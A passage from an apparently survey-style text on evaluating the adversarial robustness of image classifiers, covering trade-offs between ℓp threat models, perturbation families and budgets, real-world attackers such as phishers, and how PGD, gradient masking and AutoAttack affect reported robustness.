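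The best boundary for ℓ2 is the sphere midway between the two spheres. A point on the best ℓ∞ boundary can be found by resting a cube on top of the inner sphere and growing it until it touches the outer one. In $d$ dimensions the corners of a cube are about $\sqrt d$ times as far from its centre as its faces are, so the corners reach the outer sphere while the cube is still small. The cube's centre is then equally far from both spheres in ℓ∞ distance, so it lies on the best ℓ∞ boundary, but it is only half a cube's width above the inner sphere. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, that distance is about 0.033 in 500 dimensions and 0.008 in 10,000, while the midway sphere is always 0.15 away. A tiny ℓ2 change could therefore move a point on the inner sphere across the boundary that is best against ℓ∞ changes. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks for ℓ∞ robustness on the spheres, the networks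 lost ℓ2 robustness as the dimension rose.

Schott and colleagues wrote that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues "overfits" on the ℓ∞ norm, because ℓ2 and other attacks broke it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the theorem to reply that the network had done what it was trained to do, and Tramèr and Boneh also thought the criticism somewhat unfair. The theorem partly supports this reply. It shows that a boundary that is perfect under ℓ∞ may be weak under ℓ2, but it cannot show that this particular network failed for that reason rather than because of poor training.

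*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) extends the dual-norm argument to colour changes, which can be large in any norm. For small budgets, the risk under an ℓp attack is the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the average dual norm of the gradient, so a robust network needs small gradients. To be unaffected by colour shifts, a network also needs gradients with no component along the directions in which colour changes move the image. But it still needs some gradient along the directions that distinguish the classes. If those directions overlap with the colour directions, the gradient must lose the overlapping part and the rest must be longer to compensate, which raises the risk under ℓp attacks. In the ℓ2 case, if the useful direction lies at 45 degrees to the colour directions, the shortest sufficient gradient becomes 41% longer.

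The trade-off disappears if the useful direction is at right angles to the colour directions. The result also describes only very small changes, and its proof covers norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, so it does not formally apply to the ℓ∞ attacks that the same researchers used in their experiments. It shows that the two kinds of robustness tend to conflict, which is much weaker than the exclusion in Theorem 1.

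### How far the argument applies to photographs

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes mutually exclusive perturbations as a fundamental limitation. Tramèr and Boneh were more cautious, writing that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Networks trained on real images do show trade-offs between attacks, but these could come from the images or from how the networks learn.

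Whether robustness to ℓ2 changes conflicts with robustness to ℓ∞ changes depends on the data. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) analyses a case in which one classifier is optimal against both kinds of change when they are the same size. The best ℓ2 classifier in that case uses a single coordinate. A weight vector with one nonzero entry has the same ℓ1 and ℓ2 norm, so by the dual-norm rule the two attacks reduce its margin equally.

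Even if the pictures in a dataset are well separated by class, there may be no classifier that resists both attacks on new inputs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that pictures of different classes in four image datasets are typically three to seven times the usual attack budget apart, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those pictures exists in principle. But two random draws from the worked example above nearly always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 75 times the ℓ∞ budget, and Theorem 1 still holds there.

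Human eyesight is better evidence. Theorem 1 applies to every possible classifier, so if photographs were like the toy distribution, people could not withstand both kinds of change either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how well people label pictures under ℓ∞ attack. Their network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 test pictures. Three people labelled those 2,629, and their accuracy over the whole set is about 90%, assuming they would have labelled the rest correctly. All three belonged to the research team, and the attack was aimed at the network, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how people would do against changes designed to fool them.

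Most of the shortfall came from invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 invalid because the attack had left no clear object or had drawn one of a different class. The same paper cites work by Gaziv and colleagues in which small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution photographs, made by attacking a robust network, misled human viewers too. By contrast, an ℓ1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 completely alters about a dozen values and leaves the other three thousand unchanged, which should rarely hide an object from a person.

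People's resistance to both kinds of change is therefore imperfect but far better than Theorem 1 would allow. Photographs must contain evidence that survives both, such as the overall shape of the object. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that today's networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics of the data, which share some properties with the toy distribution. If they are right, the conflict between the two kinds of robustness comes largely from the features that networks learn, and different training could in principle reduce it.

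The invalid pictures point to a different conflict, which better training would not remove. If a budget is large enough to allow changes that alter what a picture shows, a network that gives the same answer for every picture within the budget will get those altered pictures wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested networks on pictures with small changes that had led people to change their label. The networks that best resisted ordinary adversarial examples, including adversarially trained networks, tended to agree with people least often on these pictures.

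## Choosing the perturbations to test and their sizes

Since robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another, an evaluation can find only the weaknesses its attacks cover. The evaluator therefore first chooses which perturbation sets to test and how large a change to allow in each. An ideal set would contain the changes a real adversary might make, have a limit that is easy to state and enforce, and never change the true label, but no family in use meets all three criteria.

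### One formula for many attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, describe very different attacks with the same formula. They write an attack as a function $A(x,\delta)$, which takes a picture $x$ and a list of adjustable numbers $\delta$ and returns the altered picture. The adversary then solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, A(x,\delta), y).$$

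For ordinary noise, $A(x,\delta)=x+\delta$, and maximising the loss over a norm-bounded $\delta$ is the inner maximisation of adversarial training. In other attacks, $\delta$ might hold the distances that pixels move or the brightness of artificial snowflakes, and the norm limits those numbers instead of the change in pixel values. PGD needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, so it works for any $A$ that gradients can pass through. Of the alternatives, attacks that generate the altered image with a neural network are often hard to bound, and brute-force search is slow.

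### The main families

ℓp noise is the simplest family. PGD handles ℓ∞ and ℓ2 easily because the projection is simple. ℓ1 is harder, because pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, and projecting onto the part of the ℓ1 ball inside that range is complicated. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm instead, which needs no projection. At each step it ranks the pixel values by the size of their gradients and pushes the highest-ranked ones all the way to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out. It then averages the result with the pictures from earlier steps. An average of pictures inside the set is also inside the set, so the attack never exceeds its budget.

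The drawback of ℓp noise is that the norms match human vision poorly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any ℓp norm. Also, when two altered pictures are at the same ℓ2 distance from the original, one can look nearly perfect and the other badly damaged.

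Rotation and translation need only three numbers, an angle $\phi$ and two shifts $a$ and $b$. With coordinates measured from the centre of the picture,

$$x'(i,j)=x\big(i\cos\phi-j\sin\phi+a,\; i\sin\phi+j\cos\phi+b\big),$$

and the program interpolates when the new location falls between pixels. The limits are a number of degrees and a number of pixels, which anyone can understand, and a slightly tilted camera produces the same changes. The label nearly always survives, though a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. With so few numbers, an evaluator can simply try a grid of values. Thirty-one angles and 49 shifts take 1,519 runs of the network per picture, far more than the 50 gradient steps that Kang and colleagues used for most of their attacks, but a fine grid leaves little room for an adversarial example that the search missed.

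Elastic warping moves every pixel by its own small amount. Kang and colleagues write it as

$$x'=\mathrm{Flow}(x,V),\qquad V=G * W,\qquad \|W(i,j)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

The flow field $V$ assigns a displacement to each pixel, and $\mathrm{Flow}$ sets pixel $(i,j)$ to the original picture's value at $(i,j)+V(i,j)$. If neighbouring pixels could move independently, the adversary could scramble the picture. The attack therefore optimises a rougher field $W$ and smooths it with a 25-pixel-wide Gaussian filter $G$, so that neighbours move together. The result looks like a reflection in an uneven mirror. The optimisation is difficult, and Kang and colleagues were not confident that even 100 steps had solved it, so accuracy under this attack may be a loose upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

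JPEG noise uses the way JPEG files store pictures. The format splits a picture into small patches and describes each one as a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine. The adversary may change the strength of each pattern by up to a fixed amount,

$$\|\mathrm{JPEG}(x)-\mathrm{JPEG}(x')\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

and then converts the result back to pixels. The limit is as easy to enforce as ordinary ℓ∞, and the changes have more visible structure than independent noise in each pixel.

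For colour shifts, Kaufmann and colleagues use a conversion $C$ to turn the picture into hue, saturation and brightness, add changes $\delta$ smoothed by a filter $G$, and convert it back, giving $x'=C^{-1}(C(x)+G*\delta)$. Modest colour changes over a whole picture are common in photography and rarely hide an object, though they can matter when the label depends on colour, as with some species of bird. These changes can be large in ℓp terms. Shifting every value by 0.1, for example, is more than three times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

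A patch attack leaves most of the picture alone and gives the adversary a free hand in one region:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies value by value, and the budget is the patch's area. An attacker can print a patch and stick it on an object, so this family is the most practical in the physical world. The correct label does not change as long as the patch does not cover the object. One attack by Kaufmann and colleagues draws grey prison bars across the image and optimises only the pixels inside the bars.

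A learned perceptual distance is meant to cover many of these changes at once. It compares the internal activations $\varphi$ that two pictures produce in an image classifier, and it allows any $x'$ for which $\|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$. The set includes any mixture of noise, small shifts and recolourings that stays within this limit. But there is no simple projection onto such a set, so attacks can only enforce the limit approximately, and each step requires computation through both the network that measures the distance and the one under attack. The distance is also only an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, and an optimiser may find pictures for which that estimate is wrong.

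### Setting budgets so that attacks are comparable

The budgets of these families have different units, so equal numbers do not mean equal strength. Nor can an evaluator simply convert one ℓp budget into another, because the balls have such different shapes. Kang and colleagues, who tested attacks on photographs with 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 255, therefore set budgets by effect. They trained networks of a standard architecture, ResNet-50, on 100 classes of ImageNet, and chose a range of ε for each attack by two rules:

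1. Networks trained against the smallest ε should be about as accurate on validation pictures as a network trained on unaltered ones.
2. Attacks with the largest ε should substantially reduce accuracy even after adversarial training, or alter the pictures enough to confuse people.

The first rule starts each range where the attack is nearly harmless, and the second extends it to where the attack is overwhelming. Within a range, each budget is double the one before, which gave 32 attacks in total.

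| Attack | Smallest ε | Largest ε | What ε limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 32 | Change to each pixel value |
| ℓ2 | 150 | 4,800 | Euclidean length of the change |
| ℓ1 | 9,562.5 | 612,000 | Sum of the absolute changes |
| JPEG | 0.03125 | 1 | Change to each JPEG coefficient |
| Elastic | 0.25 | 16 | Displacement in pixels, before smoothing |

The ℓ1 figures look extravagant, but the largest is only enough to switch 2,400 of the 150,528 values from black to white.

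To show what goes wrong without such rules, Kang and colleagues repeated their analysis with deliberately shortened ranges, leaving out the small budgets for the ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large ones for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ1 attack then appeared stronger than the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, but only because its weak versions were missing. Training against other attacks also seemed to give almost no protection against elastic warping, although networks trained this way did resist mild warping. Readers could not have detected either error from the shortened results alone.

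Even if the ε ranges for two attacks have comparable endpoints, they may not match in between, because doubling ε may strengthen one attack much more than the other. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that did not depend on how the scales matched. If one network outperforms another at every ε for an attack, their ranking does not depend on the choice of ε, but if their curves cross, it does, and the numbers alone cannot justify that choice.

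OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) also warns that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse a conclusion. It recommends using the widest range in which people can still recognise the pictures, and calibrating it on adversarially trained networks, because an attack uses much of a large budget only when the network is hard to fool. The same attack and budget barely altered a picture of a coffee pot when the network had no defence, but visibly mangled it when the network had a strong one.

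### Checking that the label survives

If an attack erases the object in a picture, the network's wrong answer is not a failure. Evaluators usually assume the label still holds under small ℓp budgets, but for other families of perturbation they need to ask people. Kaufmann and colleagues showed paid raters pictures altered with eight attacks at medium strength. Four raters judged each picture, either choosing from several labels or marking it as too corrupted to judge. The majority answer was right on 95.4% of the unaltered pictures and about 91% of the altered ones.

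The average hides how much worse the raters did on Glitch than on the other attacks. Glitch greys out the picture and shifts the colours within horizontal bars. It reduced the raters' accuracy to 80.2%, and they marked 16.0% of its pictures as corrupted. Their accuracy was 92.0% under elastic warping and 93.4% under JPEG noise. A network that scores 75% under Glitch is therefore much closer to human performance than one that scores 75% under JPEG noise, so an evaluator should report the human figure for each attack.

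The test was also fairly easy for the raters. The instructions told them that one of the labels offered was correct and asked them to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary. A person who had to name the object without a list of labels would probably do worse. Attacks on strong defences produce larger distortions, so pictures made against a weak network would make any attack seem to preserve the correct label more often than it does. The evaluator should show people the pictures that fooled the most robust network in the comparison, as Bartoldson and colleagues did with their own network.

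### What adversaries do outside the laboratory

Gilmer and colleagues asked which perturbation sets describe an adversary who might really exist. They sorted adversaries by what they are free to submit:

- an indistinguishable change to a picture that the adversary did not choose;
- any change to such a picture that preserves its content, as when a pirate streams a boxing match to viewers who do not mind some cropping;
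- any input that would not arouse suspicion, such as a disguise worn past a face recognition camera while guards watch;
- any input that carries a certain content, such as a spam advertisement or a working piece of malware;
- any input at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone in private.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes and found no compelling example. Most research on defences used small ℓp perturbations, which fit that case best. The paper also found the favourite example in that research, a stop sign subtly altered to mislead a self-driving car, unconvincing because a vandal could knock the sign over instead. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, and a car must cope with missing signs anyway.

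They also described a "test set attack", in which the adversary changes nothing and hopes that the model gets an ordinary picture wrong. Most image defences lower clean accuracy, so this attack succeeds more often against them.

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, replied that web advertising fits the criticised assumptions perfectly. Ad-blockers have long relied on lists of web addresses and fragments of page code, and publishers keep rewriting their pages to get past them. Facebook, for instance, repeatedly scrambles the code behind its "Sponsored" caption. Some newer ad-blockers therefore classify the page as it appears on the screen. An ad network can download such a blocker, which gives it white-box access to the classifier. It has particular adverts to show, so it cannot keep trying new ones until one gets past the blocker, and it wants users not to notice the changes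 it makes.

Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven visual ad detectors they attacked. A nearly transparent pattern, repeated across the whole page, hid every advert on their 20 test pages. One detector, which reduced a logo to a simple fingerprint, was immune to small ℓp noise but failed when they added up to three transparent rows and columns of pixels to the logo. An evaluation limited to ℓp noise would have missed that weakness.

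Kaufmann and colleagues later cited this work as an example of advertisers perturbing pixels to defeat ad-blockers. But the contest between companies that Tramèr and colleagues observed was over page code, and they made the perturbed pixels themselves. They identified a setting where small perturbations would benefit advertisers, which answers Gilmer and colleagues' demand for a plausible example, but they did not find anyone using them.

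Studies of phishing come closer to observing real attackers. Phishing pages imitate the website of a bank or a shop to steal passwords, and some detectors look for a close visual resemblance to a known brand. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. A small sample of the others used tricks known for decades.

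"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" answers the question raised by its title with "We cannot prove it (yet)". That caution is right, because a gradient attack that made the detector confidently wrong would not have appeared among the pages the detector was uncertain about.

A much larger study supports the same conclusion. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Attackers had removed the logo or the login form, changed a logo's colours, or written "FACEBOOK" in capitals in a different font. Ji and colleagues also altered logos with visible changes and with gradient-based noise, and both could defeat the detectors that rely on logos. Gradient attacks would therefore work, but attackers who can succeed by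 recolouring a logo have little reason to use them.

People who post images to promote illicit services also make visible changes to them. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports noise, odd shapes, transparent boxes and altered colours in images meant to evade content filters.

Phishing also complicates the label check, because the attacker needs to fool the visitor as well as the detector. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. Most participants recognised the clumsy pages, but most, including computing experts, fell for the best-made ones. Missing a well-made page does far more harm than missing a clumsy one, but a single accuracy figure counts both errors equally.

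For a classifier that faces attackers of this sort, recolouring, covering, cropping and replacing parts of the picture belong on the list ahead of faint noise. The evidence comes mostly from phishing and content filtering, and it reflects what attackers found easiest at the time. Apruzzese and colleagues treat the effort an attack takes as the deciding factor, so attackers could switch methods if gradient attacks became as easy as editing a logo.

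### Whether ℓp balls are still worth testing

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant ℓp perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Four years later, Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, judged that it had not. The best defences trained on the ℓp attack and did not generalise to other threats. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had then broken within its ℓ∞ budget. Their attack could change pixels by any amount, but only background pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel of the digit. The digits stayed legible, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing a random line across the digit usually produced an error within about six tries.

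One advantage of ℓp testing is its precision. Two laboratories that test a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 under ℓ∞ are working on the same problem, so each can check or refute the other's result, and public leaderboards such as RobustBench are possible. An elastic attack depends on further choices, such as the width of the smoothing filter, and the version Kang and colleagues used differs in its details from the attack they adapted. Another advantage is that a small ℓp perturbation doesn't change an image's correct label, so nobody has to relabel the altered images.

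Another argument for testing a small ℓp ball is that it lies inside the set of all changes that preserve content, so a model that fails against the ball also fails against the larger set. This holds only if the budget is small enough to preserve the label. A model that passes may still not be robust, as the background attack shows. The results also don't rank models by their robustness to other attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found some networks with no ℓ∞ robustness that withstood other attacks better than networks trained for ℓ∞.

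Goodfellow disagreed with the other members of the group about how much weight clean accuracy deserves. It is sensible to estimate how often attackers appear rather than assume that none of the inputs, or all of them, come from attackers. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker, a network's overall accuracy is $(1-q)$ times its clean accuracy plus $q$ times its robust accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 that had 76.1% clean accuracy and 0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, and an adversarially trained one that had 54.5% and 38.9%. The adversarially trained network has higher overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than about 36% of the inputs. Averaged over eight attacks outside the ℓp family, its accuracy was 10.0% against 1.6% for the ordinary network, which raises the break-even share to 72%.

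## Making each attack strong enough

Even with the perturbation set and budget fixed, measured accuracy depends on how well the attack searches the set. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was about ten points less accurate under twenty steps of PGD than under FGSM, and other defences have fallen much further under stronger attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) measured 29.35% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 defence whose developers had reported 58.6% at the same budget.

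### Loss, step size, steps and restarts

PGD can only go where the gradient of its loss leads, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, sometimes leads nowhere. A network's last layer gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, also called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the picture is

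$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is nearly zero. Suppose three classes have scores of 10, 7 and 2. The first gets a probability of about 95%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it pushes the probabilities of the wrong classes below $10^{-130}$, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, and PGD stays where it started.

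Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the scores by a constant changed none of the network's decisions but made PGD far more effective. As a general remedy they proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{m-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

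where $m$ is the highest score among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example it equals $-3/8$ at either scale, and it becomes positive only when the network gets the picture wrong. An older loss uses the numerator alone. In tests on 43 networks it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and it was never better by more than 5 points.

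An attack overshoots good points if its steps are too large, and may never reach the edge of the perturbation set if they are too small. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from twice the perturbation budget down to a hundredth of it. At all but the smallest sizes, the loss levelled off after a few steps, and no fixed size did as well as a version that adjusted its step size automatically. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

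Under ℓ1, the direction of each step also matters. Tramèr and Boneh point out that PGD's natural ℓ1 step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, so twenty steps can alter at most twenty values. In each step, their attack, SLIDE, changes all the values whose gradients are among the largest, and it raised the loss much further. It also beat the Frank-Wolfe attack that Kang and colleagues used. Tramèr and Boneh attribute that attack's weakness to its step sizes, which shrink so fast that the first few steps largely determine the result.

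Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though attacking one defence took a million. They see little reason to stop early, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack finds no new adversarial examples.

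PGD can also get stuck at a local peak, where every small step lowers the loss although higher points exist elsewhere in the set. Evaluators therefore run it from several random starting points and count a picture as robust only if every run fails. Carlini and colleagues advise using at least ten. Enough restarts can make up for a simple method. One CIFAR-10 defence had 52.81% robust accuracy when its developers ran a variant of PGD for 200 steps from 180 starting points, and 52.84% against the set of attacks that Croce and Hein later assembled, which needs much less computation.

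A levelled-off loss curve shows that the loss has stopped rising in one attack run, but it doesn't measure how robust the network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 pictures per network from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and about equally steady gradients from step to step. The step at which each picture first fooled the network distinguished the networks better. All the networks shared one small architecture, so larger ones may behave differently.

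### Single-step training

Adversarial training makes adversarial examples harder to find because the network adapts to the attack. FGSM training checks the loss only at the point a single gradient step reaches. The loss there can be low because the network classifies every allowed perturbation of the input correctly, or because its loss surface is so curved that the gradient at the starting point leads to a perturbation that doesn't fool it. In the second case, PGD can still find adversarial examples elsewhere.

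The collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, can be sudden. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, FGSM training with a random start gave 43.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a strong set of attacks, but 0% at 12/255. Two other single-step methods kept about 30% accuracy at 12/255. One adds more noise before the step, and the other penalises the network when its gradients point in different directions within the perturbation set. Single-step training can therefore produce robust networks, but checking whether it has done so requires a multi-step test.

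### Threshold filters on MNIST

Multi-step training can also end in gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh studied MNIST networks trained with PGD against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, including the one from Mądry and colleagues. In the first layer they found a few filters that act on one pixel value $x$ at a time and compute

$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha(x-0.3)\big)\quad\text{or}\quad\max\big(0,\ \alpha(x-0.7)\big),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

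These filters drown out the rest of the layer whenever they are active.

Most MNIST pixel values are 0 or 1. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a background value from 0 to at most 0.3, where both filters still return 0, so the filters really do block this noise. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 10 or an ℓ2 budget of 2 can raise a few background values to 1, which gets past the filters. But at a value of 0, a tiny increase leaves each filter's output unchanged, so its gradient is 0 and gives PGD no information about which pixels to raise. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss and found that it rises in abrupt steps with flat regions between them.

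The Boundary Attack is gradient-free. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, checking only that the label stays wrong. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test digits at an ℓ2 budget of 2. The last column counts only the digits that survived every ℓ2 attack.

| Network trained on | PGD | Boundary Attack | All ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
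| ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 together | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

An evaluator who used only PGD would conclude that training against ℓ∞ attacks gives better ℓ2 robustness than training against ℓ2 attacks. Similarly, for ℓ1, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE but 15.0% under a gradient-free attack.

The network trained on all three norms also learned threshold filters. It kept at least 70% accuracy against each gradient-based attack, but once gradient-free attacks were included, it classified only 52.4% of the digits correctly under every attack. A second version, trained on the average over the three attacks instead of the worst, reached 49.9% on the same measure. Separate networks reached 91.1% against ℓ∞, 78.5% against ℓ1 and 71.8% against ℓ2, so a single network with no trade-off could have reached about 72%. Gradient masking explains only part of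 the shortfall. In joint training on CIFAR-10, the gradient-free attack was weaker than the gradient-based ones, which gave no such sign of masking.

The MNIST result matters because the training attack was strong. Training lowers the loss on whatever examples the attack finds, so a network can reach a very low loss by masking its gradients. Against ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD, the ℓ∞-trained network had a lower training loss than the networks trained on those attacks, even though those networks were far more robust. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several norms, but both take a lot of computation.

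Masking can even affect the norm used in training. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) examined TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for any difference between the network's outputs on a clean picture and its altered copy. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, with identical settings but different random seeds. The first scored 24.41% under ten steps of PGD and 20.27% under a stronger set of attacks. The second scored 28.72% and 10.42%, so a developer who chose by PGD score would have picked the less robust network.

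With the default settings, seven of ten runs failed this way. None failed when the batch size was doubled, and a heavier penalty also made the failure rare. In some failed runs, accuracy on the altered training pictures briefly exceeded accuracy on the clean ones, which means the attack was helping the network classify them.

### Warning signs and sanity checks

Most of these failures leave traces. Carlini and colleagues collected the checks that would have exposed flawed evaluations they knew of:

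- PGD should succeed more often than a single-step attack. If it does not, something is probably wrong with the PGD attack.
- A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and a very large one should push accuracy down to guessing. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance between a digit and the most similar digit with another label is less than 9, so a claim of robustness beyond that is impossible.
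- An attack with no budget should succeed on every picture, if only by turning it into a picture of another class.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, picture by picture as well as on average. If gradient-free attacks often succeed where PGD fails, the network is very likely masking its gradients.
- Adversarial examples made against a similar network should fool the defended one less often than a direct attack does.
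- Random noise should not find adversarial examples that the attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred pictures.
- The attack should break the same network once the defence's components are removed. If it fails there too, some other part of the system is interfering with it.

They also advise against testing only with the attack used in training, and against padding a table with near-identical attacks. Evaluators should try attacks that aim for a particular wrong label as well as attacks that accept any wrong label. Anyone who invents an attack should first try it on a defence that others have already broken. Evaluators should combine the results of different attacks picture by picture. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but fool entirely different pictures, only 20% of the pictures survive both.

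Carlini and colleagues call their checks "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following them mechanically. Some completely ineffective defences could pass all of them, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not satisfy every item. According to Croce and Hein, even researchers who tried to follow the advice published poor evaluations because there was no reliable procedure that worked without tuning for each new defence.

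### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two of them use Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget to explore the allowed perturbations, and it checks its progress at shrinking intervals. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70. At each check, the attack halves its step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far. Each step also repeats a quarter of the previous move to avoid changing direction too abruptly.

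The four attacks are:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and moves towards it, again for nine wrong classes.
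4. Square, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries per picture and uses no gradients.

Aiming at specific wrong classes made the attack much stronger. Outside MNIST, targeted Auto-PGD beat an untargeted version with five restarts on 35 of 36 networks, and in one case it cut accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 recent papers. For all but one of the 49 deterministic networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The exception was the defence tested with 180 restarts. All nine randomised networks also scored lower, seven of them by more than 10 points. Some developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the sample leaves out their defences.

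Results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is not enough. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for the first two rows and 0.031, almost the same, for the others.

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
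| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The cross-entropy attack barely lowered the accuracy of the level-sets network, whose gradients vanish. FAB found no adversarial examples against k-winners-take-all, which replaces the usual activations with ones that keep only the largest values, but Square beat every gradient-based attack there. Across the 49 networks, the targeted DLR attack was the most reliable. It was always within 12 points of the best single attack, while the cross-entropy attack trailed by as much as 89.

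The Square attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.56%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 90.57%. By Carlini and colleagues' check, this suggests some gradient masking even within the ℓ∞ set, though far less than under ℓ1 and ℓ2.

### RobustBench

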